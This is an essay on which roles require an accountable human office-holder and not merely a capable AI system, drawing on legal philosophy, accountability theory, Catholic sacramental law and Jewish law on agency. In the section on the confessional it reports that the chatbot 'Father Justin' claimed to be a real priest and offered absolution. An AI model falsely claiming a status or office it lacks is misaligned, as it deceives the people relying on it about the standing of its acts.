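# Which Roles Require an Accountable Human Office-Holder Rather Than a Capable System

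## Performing a task and holding an office

Legal systems, religions and professions reserve certain acts for certain people. A priest absolves a penitent, a notary attests a signature, a judge decides a case, and an engineer seals a drawing. Somebody else may know the words, the law or the engineering just as well, but if that person does the same thing, it has no effect, or none that a court or a church will recognise.

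Most work consists of tasks, which people judge by their results, whoever or whatever does them. Reading a chest scan is a task, so if a machine does it better than a doctor, nobody needs to ask what position the machine holds. Convicting a defendant requires an office, which is a position with powers and duties that exist apart from the person who holds it. A machine that declares a defendant guilty has convicted no one, even if it has better grounds than any jury ever had. An office-holder is the person whom others appoint, ordain, commission or elect to an office. When a judge retires, the judgeship remains and its powers pass to the next office-holder.

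Holding an office involves performing many tasks. A judge spends far more time reading files than pronouncing judgments, and as long as only trained people could do the reading, there was little reason to distinguish the tasks from the office. AI systems now match or exceed skilled people at many professional tasks, so competence alone no longer determines who should fill a role.

### Normative powers

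The court has a normative power that the reciting machine lacks, which is the ability to change people's rights, duties or status by an act done for that purpose. The idea began in legal theory. In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, the legal philosopher Murphy (2025) recounts that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld defined a legal power as the power to change one's own or another person's legal situation. Someone who offers to sell a car gives the other party such a power, because accepting the offer binds them both.

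Hohfeld's definition of a power is too broad. *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* notes that under it even a lawbreaker exercises a power, since the offence makes the offender liable to arrest and gives the police new powers. The philosopher Joseph Raz raised the same difficulty in 1972, pointing out that people who assault a neighbour or move house change their legal position without exercising any power. He proposed that an act exercises a power only if the law attaches a legal change to it because people should be able to bring about that change when they want to. Signing a will meets this test, but moving house does not, because people move for many reasons and the legal changes follow whether or not they want them.

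Raz's fuller definition requires only that people normally perform acts of a given type because they want the legal result. Someone who signs a contract while distracted can therefore still meet it. For the same reason, the definition does not exclude a machine merely because nobody can say what, if anything, it wants. A machine would still have the power only if a rule conferred it.

Raz went further, and held that outside law and custom a moral power, such as the power to bind oneself by a promise, exists simply because it is desirable that people should have it. Murphy calls this step "extraordinary" and undefended, but the two agree about institutions. A dean has the power to suspend students if the university's rules provide for it, and Murphy says it is immaterial whether a faculty committee would use the power better. The same applies to machines. Proof that a system would sentence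 offenders more fairly than judges do is an argument, perhaps a very good one, for changing the rules on sentencing, but it does not give the system the power to sentence anyone under the current rules.

Raz said that these powers bring about change "normatively" and not "causally". Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, suggests this could mean that speaking the words of a promise is part of what being obliged consists in, rather than a cause of the obligation. A verdict fits this account well. A machine that forecast every jury's verdict without error would not change any defendant's status, because a forecast of a conviction is not part of the conviction.

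### Words that act, and why they work

The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the classic account of such words in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He coined the term "performative utterance" for an utterance in which saying something is doing it. Whoever says "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" while smashing the bottle against the bow is naming the ship, and it makes no sense to ask whether the sentence is true.

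The act can still go wrong. Austin requires that there be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, that the people and circumstances be right for it, and that everyone carry it out correctly and completely. If the procedure presupposes certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must also have them and behave accordingly afterwards. If the procedure, the people or the execution are wrong, the act misfires and is void. For example, a couple is not married if the ship's purser conducts the wedding instead of the captain. If only the sincerity or the follow-through is missing, Austin calls this an abuse, but the act stands, so a man who promises without intending to keep his word has still made a promise.

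A common complaint about machines is that they do not mean what they say, but the stronger objection to the machine in the courtroom is that it has no position there. Austin rejected the idea that spoken words merely report an inward act, which he said would give the bigamist an excuse for his "I do". On his scheme, a speaker who lacks the appropriate inner state usually still performs the act, though it is hollow, whereas one who lacks the required appointment does not perform it at all. The exceptions include words not uttered seriously, such as an actor's lines on a stage, which he set aside.

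Austin imagines a passer-by who sees a ship on the stocks, smashes the bottle, proclaims "I name this ship the Mr. Stalin" and kicks away the chocks. Everyone agrees that he has not named the ship, but this could be for any of three reasons. He may have lacked the capacity to name it, there may be no accepted procedure for people without even a plausible claim to that capacity, or getting appointed may be part of the procedure, and he skipped it. Austin thought the choice between these explanations did not matter in theory. It matters a good deal for machines, because the remedies differ. If only an appointment is missing, someone with authority can supply one, but if the rules contain no way of appointing a machine, a legislature or a church has to create one first.

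Austin says that a jury's finding "makes a convicted felon" by virtue of the jury's official position, yet the finding still purports to be right or wrong on the evidence. Reaching a verdict therefore includes the task of judging the evidence. Austin draws the same distinction between assessing damages and awarding them. A machine could assess damages, perhaps better than the court, while the court still made the award.

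The philosopher John Searle explains the force of a person's say-so by collective acceptance. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones is left, but people go on treating the line as a boundary they may not cross. The wall kept people out by its physical structure, whereas the stones do so through a status that people accept. Searle calls this kind of function a status function and gives its general form as "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill or a person counts as president. The status carries what he calls deontic powers, his shorthand for rights, duties, authorisations, permissions and the like.

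An office is a status function that people have assigned to a person, but the formula does not require X to be human. Searle allows cases with no physical X, such as a corporation, which is created by declaration and is not any physical object. He also allows informal cases. *Human Social Reality and Language* describes a group that agrees it had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. Treating her this way makes her something like the boss, even though no earlier rule gave her that status. A group that would never act against its software's recommendation may be closer than it realises to giving the software a similar status.

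The formula is harder to apply to an office than to a banknote, however, because an office carries duties as well as a status. For Searle, a duty gives those who recognise it a reason to act, whatever they want. People could count a machine as a magistrate, and its orders would then be binding. But if the machine could not recognise a duty as a reason to act, they would have filled only the part of the office that consists of powers.

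### Done well, permitted, effective

Anyone judging an official act can ask whether the actor did it well, whether the rules permitted it, and whether it took effect. People often confuse these questions, but their answers vary independently. An act is valid if it takes effect under the rules that govern it, and lawful, or "licit" in canon (church) law, if the rules permitted it.

| Act | Done well? | Permitted? | Took effect? |
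|---|---|---|---|
| An umpire mistakenly gives a batsman out | No | Yes | Yes, the batsman is out |
| A landowner sells a field after promising a neighbour not to sell to that buyer | Perhaps | No, the owner breaks a duty to the neighbour | Yes, the buyer owns the field |
| A passer-by names a ship, with every word correct | Yes | No | No |
| A machine recites the verdict that the evidence supports | Yes | Perhaps nothing forbids it | No |

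The landowner's case is the easiest to overlook. Someone can have the power to do something without having permission to do it, so lawmakers who want to keep machines out of a role have two options. They can forbid the use of a machine and punish anyone who ignores the ban, while leaving the act itself valid, or they can make the act void. Making the act void protects the office more strictly, but it often harms people who did nothing wrong, such as a couple who believed they were married.

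### Accountability

People who argue that a machine should not hold an office tend to say that it cannot be accountable. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, complains that the word has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposes a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A surgeon who appears before a disciplinary tribunal after a botched operation is accountable in this sense.

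Scholars dispute the last element, consequences, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens insists on it because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow in a particular case, separates being held to account from handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because it also covers rewards and the work of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

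An AI system can explain its conduct and answer questions on request, but it is much less clear what facing consequences would mean for it. Two popular substitutes do not meet the definition. A complete log of what a system did provides transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability, since openness does not by itself lead any particular forum to scrutinise the conduct. An off switch provides control, but control includes many ways of directing behaviour that require no explanation. Still, the definition does not require the actor to be a human being, since Bovens explicitly says it can be an organisation.

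Liability, blame and causation also differ from accountability. Suppose the brakes of a delivery van fail and the van hits a cyclist. The worn brakes caused the injury. The company that owns the van may be liable, meaning that the law can make it pay for the harm or punish it. The mechanic who skipped the inspection deserves blame, a moral judgment that anyone can make and that does not require the mechanic to appear before anyone. The fleet manager, who never touched the van, may have to go before a safety authority, explain how the company schedules its inspections, and risk losing a licence. Only this last case is accountability in Bovens's sense. Holding someone accountable usually includes finding causes. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists this alongside setting standards for conduct and building the capacity to sanction.

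In a large organisation, a forum may not know whom to summon. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The forum can call the organisation, the person at the top, any member, or each individual for their own part. Bovens thinks the last option is the most morally adequate because it takes account of what each person did. In the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, for example, ordering secret accounts to be opened was different from processing data as a junior statistician. This option is also the hardest to carry out, because outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what, and adding software does not make that easier.

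### Instruments, delegates and office-holders

People have long used machines in performative acts. Austin mentions that one can place a bet by putting a coin in a totalisator, the machine that pools wagers at a racetrack. The bettor makes the bet, and the totalisator is an instrument, like a judge's pen. An act performed through an instrument remains the user's own.

Delegation means giving another party a task or a power to exercise on one's behalf. The party who gives it is the principal, and the delegate makes choices for the principal. An owner who authorises an agent to sell a house, for example, accepts the risk of being bound to a contract at a price the owner may never have seen. In parliamentary systems, as Bovens describes them, delegation forms a chain from voters to representatives to ministers to civil servants, and accountability runs back up the same chain.

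An office-holder, such as a minister, can also be a delegate, but the powers come with the position. A sheriff who sells a debtor's goods under a court's writ is not acting for the debtor, and the debtor cannot withdraw the sheriff's authority the way a house owner can usually dismiss an agent. The next sheriff will have the same power without a new agreement.

The same software can fill different roles depending on how it is used. It is an instrument when it lays out an order that a judge has already decided on. When it settles small claims up to a limit set by an insurer, it does the work of a delegate, whatever the law calls it. In an intermediate case, the system composes the decision and a human signs it without reading it. The software is still formally an instrument, even though the human supplied only the signature.

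### Five reasons to require a person

When a rule demands a particular kind of person, the people who made it may have had one of five reasons.

- Competence: the rule keeps out those who would do the work badly. A licence or a degree stands in for a direct test of skill.
- Standing: the actor has to belong to the community, or share the duty, on whose behalf he or she acts. An outsider who performs flawlessly is still an outsider.
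- Witness: someone must have been present, and must be able to say later what happened.
- Judgment: the people whom a decision affects should have it from someone who weighs their case and could have decided otherwise.
- Answerability: somebody must be there afterwards to explain, take questions and bear the consequences, which is accountability attached to a role in advance.

The later sections test which reason explains the requirement for a person in each role. A rule can rest on several reasons at once, and its drafters sometimes do not say which, or give one when the rule's details fit another better. One test is to suppose that the machine never makes a mistake. If there would then be no case for requiring a person, the requirement rests only on competence, and good enough evidence about the machine should be able to change it. Evidence about error rates will not refute any case that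 remains.

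## Validity: who can administer a sacrament

Catholic theologians worked through a version of this test many centuries before machines made it relevant to them. They started from the opposite case, asking whether the acts of a priest with the right position but a bad character were valid. Their answer grew into an unusually detailed set of rules on who must perform an act for it to take effect.

The sacraments are seven rites through which Catholics believe God gives grace, his unearned help. They are baptism, confirmation, the Eucharist (in which a priest consecrates bread and wine at Mass), penance (confession and absolution), the anointing of the sick, holy orders (ordination) and marriage.

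### The Donatists

In 303 the Roman emperor Diocletian began a persecution of Christians, and officials in North Africa ordered clergy to hand over their copies of scripture. Some complied. When Carthage got a new bishop a few years later, his opponents argued that his consecration was invalid because one of the men who performed it had handed over scriptures, and they elected a rival. Their movement, named after a later rival bishop, Donatus, competed with the Catholic Church in North Africa for more than a century. Donatists rebaptised Catholics who joined them, reasoning that a minister who had lost the Holy Spirit could not pass it on.

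They had a respectable precedent in Cyprian, a bishop of Carthage executed by the Romans in 258, who had held that baptism by heretics was invalid. The principle behind his view, that nobody gives what he does not have, also sounds like common sense.

Augustine, the bishop of Hippo, preached in reply that it is Christ who baptises, whether the minister is Peter, Paul or even Judas. The Vatican's doctrinal office still relies on that passage, most recently in the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Responses to Questions Proposed on the validity of Baptism* (2020). Augustine also had a practical argument against the Donatist bishop Petilian, who taught that the minister's clean conscience cleanses the recipient. Nobody can see into a minister's conscience, so on Petilian's view no Christian could be sure that his own baptism had worked.

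Augustine held that people baptized in a breakaway church had received a valid baptism and did not need another, but he conceded that it did them no good until they came back.

### Matter, form, minister and intention

Later theologians summed up Augustine's position in the phrase *ex opere operato*. A course handout of texts by Garrigou-Lagrange, a twentieth-century Dominican theologian, translates it literally as "by the very work performed", as opposed to the working of the person who performs it. The phrase means that the rite does not draw its power from the minister's merits. Somebody must still perform the rite, so the phrase does not imply that a machine could be the minister.

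A valid sacrament requires the right matter, the right form, a minister whom the rules recognise for that sacrament, and the right intention on the minister's part. In baptism, the matter is washing with water, and the form is a sentence that begins "I baptize you" and invokes the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit by name.

Intention is the requirement that matters most for machines. Thomas Aquinas gave the standard explanation in the thirteenth century, in question 64 of the third part of his *Summa Theologiae* (English translation at New Advent). People wash each other with water for hygiene, health or fun. The purpose of the person washing, expressed by the words, makes a particular washing a baptism.

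The minister needs only to intend to do what the Church does. An unbeliever who thinks baptism achieves nothing can still baptise, because he knows that the Church means something by the rite and can intend to do that. If a priest's mind wanders halfway through a baptism, the intention he started with is enough to make it valid. A wicked further purpose does not invalidate a sacrament either, so a priest who consecrates a host to use it for sorcery has still consecrated it. A minister who performs the rite as a joke, however, does not administer a sacrament.

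Requiring intention seems to bring back the uncertainty Augustine objected to in Petilian's view, since nobody can see an intention either. Aquinas raises this objection and prefers the view that the minister acts in the person of the whole Church. On this view, the spoken words already express the Church's intention, which is enough unless the minister or the recipient outwardly expresses the contrary. Intention then becomes nearly public, and a sceptic might ask why a loudspeaker could not supply it.

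Catholic practice has not gone that far. *Gestis Verbisque* (2024), a note from the same doctrinal office, now called the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, gives the example of Mormon baptism. Mormons use water and name the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, but the Dicastery holds that they mean something essentially different by those names, and that this corrupts the minister's intention. Correct words are therefore good evidence of the intention, but the minister must still have it.

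### Living instruments, axes and angels

Aquinas calls the minister an instrument, the same word used earlier for a judge's pen. God is the principal cause of what happens in the recipient, and he works through the minister. A priest need not be a good man to administer a valid sacrament, just as a pipe can carry water whether it is silver or lead, and a doctor can heal whether or not he is healthy himself. Christ can work through good ministers as living instruments and wicked ones as lifeless instruments, as a workman can use his hand or an axe.

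Aquinas's requirement of intention rules out a machine as the minister of a sacrament, even if a bad priest is like an axe. An axe needs no intention because the workman moves it. A minister moves his limbs by his own will, so he must submit that will to the purpose of the one he serves. A wicked priest can still do this, because he is lifeless only in the sense that he lacks charity, the love of God.

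Aquinas also asks whether angels can administer sacraments. This is his closest parallel to a faultless machine, since angels outrank every human minister and would presumably make no mistakes. He answers that the task still belongs to human beings, because the power of the sacraments comes from Christ's suffering, and Christ suffered as a man, with a nature that human beings share and angels do not. Of the five reasons for requiring a person, this one is standing, and evidence of superior performance does not affect it.

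Aquinas allows one exception. God did not limit his own power, so he could authorise an angel to administer a sacrament. If a good angel performed the rite, people should treat it as valid because God must have willed it. A rite performed by demons, who are "lying spirits", would be invalid. God could therefore vary the requirement for a human minister, but Aquinas gives no sign that the Church could.

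An old theology manual on the Catholic Treasury Network site distinguishes consecrating the bread from bringing it to someone. Some saints, such as Stanislaus Kostka, are said to have received communion from an angel. According to the manual, the bread was already consecrated, so the story gives no reason to think that an angel can consecrate. Bringing communion to someone is much closer to a task than consecrating it is, and the Church today lets suitably appointed lay people do it.

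### What the Code requires

The Vatican's 1983 *Code of Canon Law* contains the current rules for Latin (western) Catholics. In the table, a "faculty" is an authorisation that a priest gets from a bishop, another competent superior, or directly from the law.

| Sacrament | Whose act makes it valid | Canons |
|---|---|---|
| Baptism | Normally a bishop, priest or deacon; in necessity, anyone with the right intention | 849, 861 |
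| Confirmation | A bishop, or a priest with a faculty to confirm | 882 |
| Eucharist | A validly ordained priest alone | 900 |
| Penance | A priest alone, who also needs a faculty to hear confessions unless the penitent is in danger of death | 965, 966, 976 |
| Anointing of the sick | A priest alone | 1003 |
| Holy orders | A consecrated bishop, ordaining a baptised man | 1012, 1024 |
| Marriage | The couple, by their consent, normally before an authorised official and two witnesses | 1057, 1108 |

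The rows on baptism and marriage need explanation. Under canon 861, anyone with the right intention baptises "licitly" in a case of necessity, which strictly settles only whether the act is permitted. The rule on validity is in canon 849, which requires true water and the proper words, and in the Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, under which even an unbaptised person can baptise. Theologians in the Latin tradition hold that the spouses confer the sacrament of marriage on each other, but the canons on consent do not call them ministers. Under canon 1057, their consent makes the marriage, and no human power can supply it for them. The official asks for their consent and receives it in the Church's name. If he lacks authority, the marriage is usually void, though canon 144 on supplied authority makes some of these marriages valid.

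Requiring a priest to have the faculty to hear confessions adds to the older theory. Aquinas thought that a suspended priest keeps his power and loses only the permission to use it. Under the Vatican's canon 966, a priest without the faculty cannot validly absolve anyone. The exception is danger of death, when any priest can absolve the person, even if an approved priest is present.

The table does not list skill, because a priest who mumbles, gives foolish advice and knows little theology still absolves as effectively as a saintly one. A layman cannot absolve anyone, even if he has a doctorate and is good at consoling people.

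### "We baptize"

In June 2020 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith ruled that baptisms were invalid if the minister had said "We baptize you" instead of "I baptize you", and that the people concerned needed to be baptized outright. Some celebrants had used the plural and added the names of parents, godparents and the community to make the family feel included.

The Congregation gave two reasons. First, no one, not even a priest, may alter a formula that the Church regards as received from Christ. Second, a minister who says "we" claims to act for the people in the room, when he should be acting in the person of Christ. The Congregation added that the minister is not "a functionary who carries out a role entrusted to him".

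The second reason cannot rest on the pronoun alone. Greek Christians baptise with a passive formula, "The servant of God is baptized", which has no "I" in it, and Rome accepts their baptisms. Aquinas knew this, and he rejected the argument that "we" fails merely because it departs from the Latin wording. He objected to the plural because it expresses several people jointly conferring one baptism, when there is one Christ for a minister to represent. The ruling makes sense on that reading, though it makes the baptism's validity depend on one word that the deacon used to be friendly.

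The consequences spread because, under canon 842, an unbaptised person cannot validly receive any other sacrament. Matthew Hood, a priest near Detroit, read the ruling and remembered a family video of his baptism in 1990. *Local priest’s invalid baptism had ripple effect on sacraments, archdiocese says*, in Detroit Catholic, reported that the deacon in the video says "We baptize", so Hood had never validly received baptism, confirmation or ordination. For three years he had said Mass, heard confessions and anointed the sick, none of it validly. He was baptised on 9 August 2020 and ordained a priest on 17 August.

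The baptisms he performed himself were valid because he used water and the right words and had the right intention, even though he was not a priest and most of the babies were presumably in no danger. This is the clearest evidence that the emergency condition in canon 861 determines whether a person is permitted to baptize, not whether the baptism is valid.

The deacon had said "we" at baptisms from 1986 to 1999, and the Archdiocese of Detroit began looking for everyone affected. A few weeks later, Oklahoma City found that one of its priests had also been invalidly baptized, according to Catholic World Report's *Invalidly baptized Oklahoma priest baptized and 're-ordained'* (2020). In Phoenix, the priest Andres Arango had said "we" from 1995 until 2021, and a diocesan spokeswoman estimated that thousands of people were affected, DW reported.

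Detroit's archbishop, Allen Vigneron, reassured his people that God has bound himself to the sacraments but is not bound by them, so those who had come to Hood in good faith "did not walk away empty-handed". On this account, a valid sacrament is a guaranteed channel of grace but not the only one, which makes a strict law of validity easier to live with than a strict law of, say, property titles.

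Hood's case also fits badly with Searle's view that collective acceptance creates status. Everybody, including his archbishop, accepted Hood as a priest, but he was not one. Searle could answer that what Catholics collectively accept is the rule, and that Hood did not satisfy it. A Catholic theologian would go further and say that acceptance has no bearing on whether someone is a priest.

*Gestis Verbisque* followed in February 2024, after bishops and cardinals had complained of a growing number of invalid celebrations. In it, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith kept the 2020 rule and set it in a general account of matter, form and intention. Any change to the words is gravely unlawful, but a small change that preserves the meaning leaves the sacrament valid, and the Dicastery decides doubtful cases. The Dicastery also holds that the Church may regulate the rites but has no power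 over their substance. Most other institutions could change their rules to admit a machine, as a parliament could by passing a law to allow machine magistrates. On the Church's position, no pope or council could make such a change if the human minister belongs to the substance.

### A machine in the confessional

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a California organisation that explains and defends the Catholic faith, launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which appeared as a priest in a clerical collar. It told users that it was a real priest. It offered absolution to one user who confessed, and told another that Gatorade could be used for an emergency baptism. Within days Catholic Answers removed the collar and the title, renaming the chatbot Justin, and pointed out that it did not need to be laicised because it had never been a priest.

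The Gatorade answer was an ordinary mistake, of a sort that better training would fix. Four years earlier, a Detroit priest explaining the Hood case had given Mountain Dew as an example of what one cannot baptise with. But the absolution would have been void even if every answer had been perfect, for several independent reasons.

One requirement is status. Only a priest can absolve, only a baptised man can become a priest, and under canon 864 only a person can be baptised. The Latin word for "person" there is *homo*, a human being, so software would not qualify even if the law recognised it as a person. Lazzari (2024), in *Why Angels And Aliens Do Not Receive The Sacraments*, defends a similar limit for intelligent extraterrestrials. He argues that beings made of sufficiently different matter would not share human nature, and so would not be joined to Christ through the sacraments in the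 way that human beings are. If intelligent aliens are excluded on these grounds, machines would be excluded even if they were intelligent and conscious.

Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, has questioned the traditional view that ordination changes what a man is. She told Sigal Samuel of Vox in 2019 that AI pushes Catholicism towards a "post-human priesthood". She said a robot priest could be gender-neutral and that, given the sexual abuse crisis, she might want one.

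The traditional reply is that ordination does confer a permanent character, which a robot cannot receive because it cannot be baptized. This only restates the claim Delio doubts. Her point about abuse is a serious argument about whom the Church should trust with people, but it has no bearing on validity. If a priest's crimes do not void his sacraments, validity does not depend on the minister's conduct, so a robot's harmlessness cannot supply it. The disagreement is over whether the Church created priestly status and could change it. If Delio is right about that, the Church could in principle ordain anything.

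Intention is a separate obstacle. Baptism shows it best, because the minister need not be ordained or even baptized. Canon 861 again uses the word *homo*, but suppose that word were removed. Even then, it is not obvious whether an AI agent could intend to do what the Church does, because Aquinas requires so little. The agent need not believe or feel anything about baptism, but it would have to adopt the Church's purpose as its own. Current agents do at least form plans and carry them out. However, Aquinas is describing a will that submits itself, and the Dicastery holds that intention makes the sacrament "a truly human act, removed from any automatism". That phrase is suggestive but weak evidence of how the Dicastery would judge an artificial mind, because it was written about careless and inventive clergy. Of all the obstacles, this one depends most on unsettled questions about what AI systems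 are.

Sacraments also involve a bodily act. A chatbot cannot pour water, and the Vatican's council for communications declared in 2002 that there are no sacraments on the internet. A robot arm can pour water, but the Dicastery defines the matter of a sacrament as a human action through which Christ acts, and ties its bodily side to the belief that God took on a human body. Better robotics would not make the robot's movement a human action.

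### Pressing play

Cases in which a human takes part are harder. Suppose a nurse who cannot speak pours water over a dying newborn's head and plays a recording of the baptismal formula on her phone. She has the intention and performs the washing, but it is unclear whether she has said the words through an instrument, as a bettor places a bet through a totalisator.

There is a decent case that she has baptised the child. The canons on baptism require the proper form of words and do not mention recordings. In the anointing of the sick, a priest should use his own hand but may use an instrument for a grave reason, and in a wedding, people who cannot speak may consent by equivalent signs. Under canon 10 of the Code, a church law voids an act only if it expressly says so. The case against her starts from the word "I", because the voice on the phone belongs to someone who is not washing this child.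 The Congregation also puts great weight on the minister speaking in the person of Christ. These texts do not settle the question. If the child lived, a priest would probably baptise it conditionally, as canon 869 prescribes when doubt remains after a serious investigation.

In the reverse case, a human says the words and a machine pours the water. Aquinas considered this with two people, one saying the words and the other dipping the child, and concluded that neither baptises. The speaker cannot truthfully say "I baptize you", since he is not doing the washing. If the machine is only a motorised jug that the speaker controls, one can still say that he washes. But if the machine determines when and whom to wash, he is in the same position as Aquinas's speaker.

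The same problem arises when a priest sets up an automatic font on Monday and is away when it runs on Thursday. He had an intention on Monday, and Aquinas allows that an earlier intention can suffice for a minister whose attention wanders during the rite. But that minister is still present and performing the rite. Nobody is performing it at the font on Thursday, and what the priest has done is closer to trying to appoint a delegate than to using an instrument.

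Catholic law allows a bride or groom to marry by proxy under canon 1105, but only with a signed mandate to marry a specific person, which the proxy must carry out personally. If the absent party changes their mind before the ceremony, the marriage is void even if nobody present knows. The proxy acts almost purely as an instrument, delivering consent that must remain the absent party's own until it takes effect, yet the law still requires a named person to do it.

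### Discipline

For a sacrament to be valid, the law requires the minister to have the right status and intention, but it doesn't require anyone to be answerable for the act. A priest who has lost his faculty in disgrace can still validly absolve a dying man. The law deals with bad ministers by other means.

A candidate for the priesthood must be at least twenty-five, complete years of philosophy and theology, and satisfy his bishop about his character. He gets the faculty to hear confessions only if an examination or other evidence shows that he is suitable, and a bishop can later revoke it for a grave cause. Anyone who performs a priest's or bishop's reserved acts without holding that order becomes "irregular", which bars him from ordination unless he gets a dispensation. The Dicastery wants "exemplary punishment" for ministers who alter the matter or form, including those whose changes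 leave the sacrament valid. In Bovens's terms, the priest is the actor and the bishop is the forum, and this relation holds whether or not a particular sacrament took effect. Canon 877 supports this accountability by requiring the pastor to record in the parish register who performed each baptism.

A priest's misconduct can still affect whether his absolution is valid. Absolution requires a faculty, so if a bishop withdraws it as a disciplinary measure, the priest can no longer absolve, except in danger of death. Under canon 977, a priest also cannot validly absolve his own partner in a sexual sin, with the same exception, though this does not affect his absolution of other penitents.

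Keeping discipline mostly separate from validity protects parishioners, who cannot investigate their priest. Augustine objected to Petilian that nobody could rely on a sacrament that a hidden sin might void. Augustine's solution works for hidden sins but not for hidden defects of status, and Hood's parishioners could no more detect his defect than a Donatist could know what was on his bishop's conscience.

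## Standing: acting for others under a duty one shares

Aquinas excluded angels from administering sacraments because Christ suffered as a human being and angels are not human. Jewish law applies a similar idea to more ordinary acts, most of which need no ordained minister. A Jew can perform many religious duties for others, but only if those duties also bind the performer.

### The best shofar blower in town

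Jews have a duty to hear the shofar, a ram's horn, at the Jewish New Year. One person blows it, and those who listen fulfil their duty. Under the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200, a deaf-mute, a person of unsound mind or a minor cannot blow it for the community. The general rule is that someone who does not have a duty cannot fulfil it for the community (*Rosh Hashanah.29*, in Sefaria's online library of Jewish texts).

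Skill makes no difference. Torah In Motion's *Rosh Hashanah 29* gives the example of a twelve-year-old boy who blows the shofar better than anyone else in the congregation. He cannot blow it for them until he turns thirteen, and then he can even if he has not improved.

Someone who has already fulfilled his own duty can still perform it for others. In the Talmud, the record of later rabbis' debates about the Mishnah, Ahava son of Rabbi Zeira teaches that a person who has already recited a blessing for himself can, for most blessings, recite it again for others, because all Jews are responsible for one another. But his duty must be of the same grade as theirs, so someone whose duty comes only from the rabbis cannot discharge another person's duty that comes from the Torah.

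A note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Rosh Hashanah.3.10* explains that deaf-mutes were excluded because they could not learn their obligations, and that a deaf person trained in sign language no longer falls under the exclusion. An AI system can explain the laws of the shofar better than most congregants, so ignorance would not exclude it. But knowing the laws does not create a duty, since a gentile professor of Talmud knows them and has no duty to hear a shofar. To act for others, an AI system would need a duty of its own and would have to be at fault if it neglected that duty.

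Yeshivat Har Etzion, a religious college in Israel, distinguishes commandments that require a recitation from those aimed at a result, which are closer to tasks. For instance, a child can immerse new kitchen vessels in a ritual bath if an adult supervises.

### Who can be an agent

Jewish law also has a general doctrine of agency, under which a person's agent counts as that person. Kiddushin 41b (translated on Sefaria) discusses the share of a crop that a farmer sets aside for the priests. An agent may set this share aside for the farmer and has some discretion over its size. If the farmer expected to give a fiftieth and the agent gives a fortieth or a sixtieth, the gift is still valid.

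The agent must, however, be a "member of the covenant", that is, a Jew. The rabbis derive this from the words "you also" in Numbers 18:28. They also hold that a slave cannot receive a divorce document for a woman, because the laws of marriage and divorce do not apply to him. The gentile's case is more surprising, because he can validly set aside a share of his own crop but cannot do it for a Jew. A Jew also cannot be a gentile's agent, so the rule is hard to explain as a judgment about who is reliable.

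Someone who cannot be an agent can still carry a message. The medieval philosopher and jurist Maimonides gives an example in *הלכות שלוחין ושותפין פרק ב*, the chapter on agents in his law code. A father sends his young son to a shop for oil, and the boy loses both the oil and the change. The shopkeeper bears the loss, because the father sent the child only to convey the order, and the shopkeeper should have sent the goods back with someone competent. On this view, an AI agent that places orders would be in the boy's position.

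Even a qualified agent cannot perform every duty for someone else. *Halakhic Agency (Sheliḥut) and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of sources in the Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics, includes a medieval commentary on why a man cannot tell his friend to sit in a festival booth for him. A later commentator answers that an agent's act can count as the sender's, but the agent's body cannot. If the friend puts on tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) for him, the act may count as the man's, but the tefillin are still on the friend's head.

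### A bill of divorce

A Jewish marriage ends when the husband gives his wife a *get*, a bill of divorce. If the *get* is invalid, she is still married, and any child she later has with another man faces serious legal restrictions.

Deuteronomy 24 describes a husband who "writes her" a bill of divorce, or get, and the rabbis concluded that the scribe has to write it for that particular woman. The Mishnah's tractate on divorce applies this rule even to documents whose wording is perfect. A man who hears scribes reading out a practice get that contains his own name and his wife's cannot use it. A man with two wives of the same name cannot order a get for the elder and give it to the younger, nor can he order one and decide afterwards which wife it is for. Under this rule, gets that software generated in advance for every couple in town would be invalid, even if the wording were correct.

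Scribes may still prepare the standard wording in advance if they leave blanks for the names and the date. The Mishnah even lets a deaf-mute or a minor write a get. The Talmud narrows this permission, and one opinion requires a competent adult to stand over the writer. The Talmud excludes a gentile scribe because he acts on his own mind, whatever anyone standing over him intends. This suggests the odd result that greater autonomy would make a machine less suitable. A simple printer resembles the supervised child, whose hand serves another person's purpose, whereas an AI agent that plans its own work resembles the gentile. In practice, rabbinical courts avoid the problem by having a Jewish scribe write each get by hand.

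If a husband tells three men to write a get and give it to his wife, they must write it themselves. The fourth-century rabbi Rava explained that the men hold "mere words", which they cannot pass on to another agent. An agent who has the finished document can hand it to someone else if he falls ill. Rava's reasoning would therefore count against a husband telling an AI to find and instruct a scribe, even if the AI could be an agent. Rava's contemporary Abaye thought the reason was the husband's embarrassment at more people knowing, which an AI that kept the matter private might not cause.

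The rabbis were less strict about documents that only record something. According to one reading in the Talmud (Sefaria, *Gittin 10a*), documents from gentile courts are valid when they only serve as proof, but not when they themselves bring about a legal change, as a get does, even though the gentile clerk is equally competent in both cases.

### Machine-made matzah

Jews eat matzah, unleavened bread, throughout Passover, but the commandment to eat it applies on the first night. The rabbis read the instruction to "guard" the matzah in Exodus 12:17 as requiring somebody to watch over the matzah for that night with the commandment in mind. The *Shulchan Aruch*, the standard sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, therefore bars a gentile, a deaf-mute, a person of unsound mind or a minor from kneading or baking it. For the rest of the week the matzah only has to be unleavened, so baking it is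 a task that anyone capable can do.

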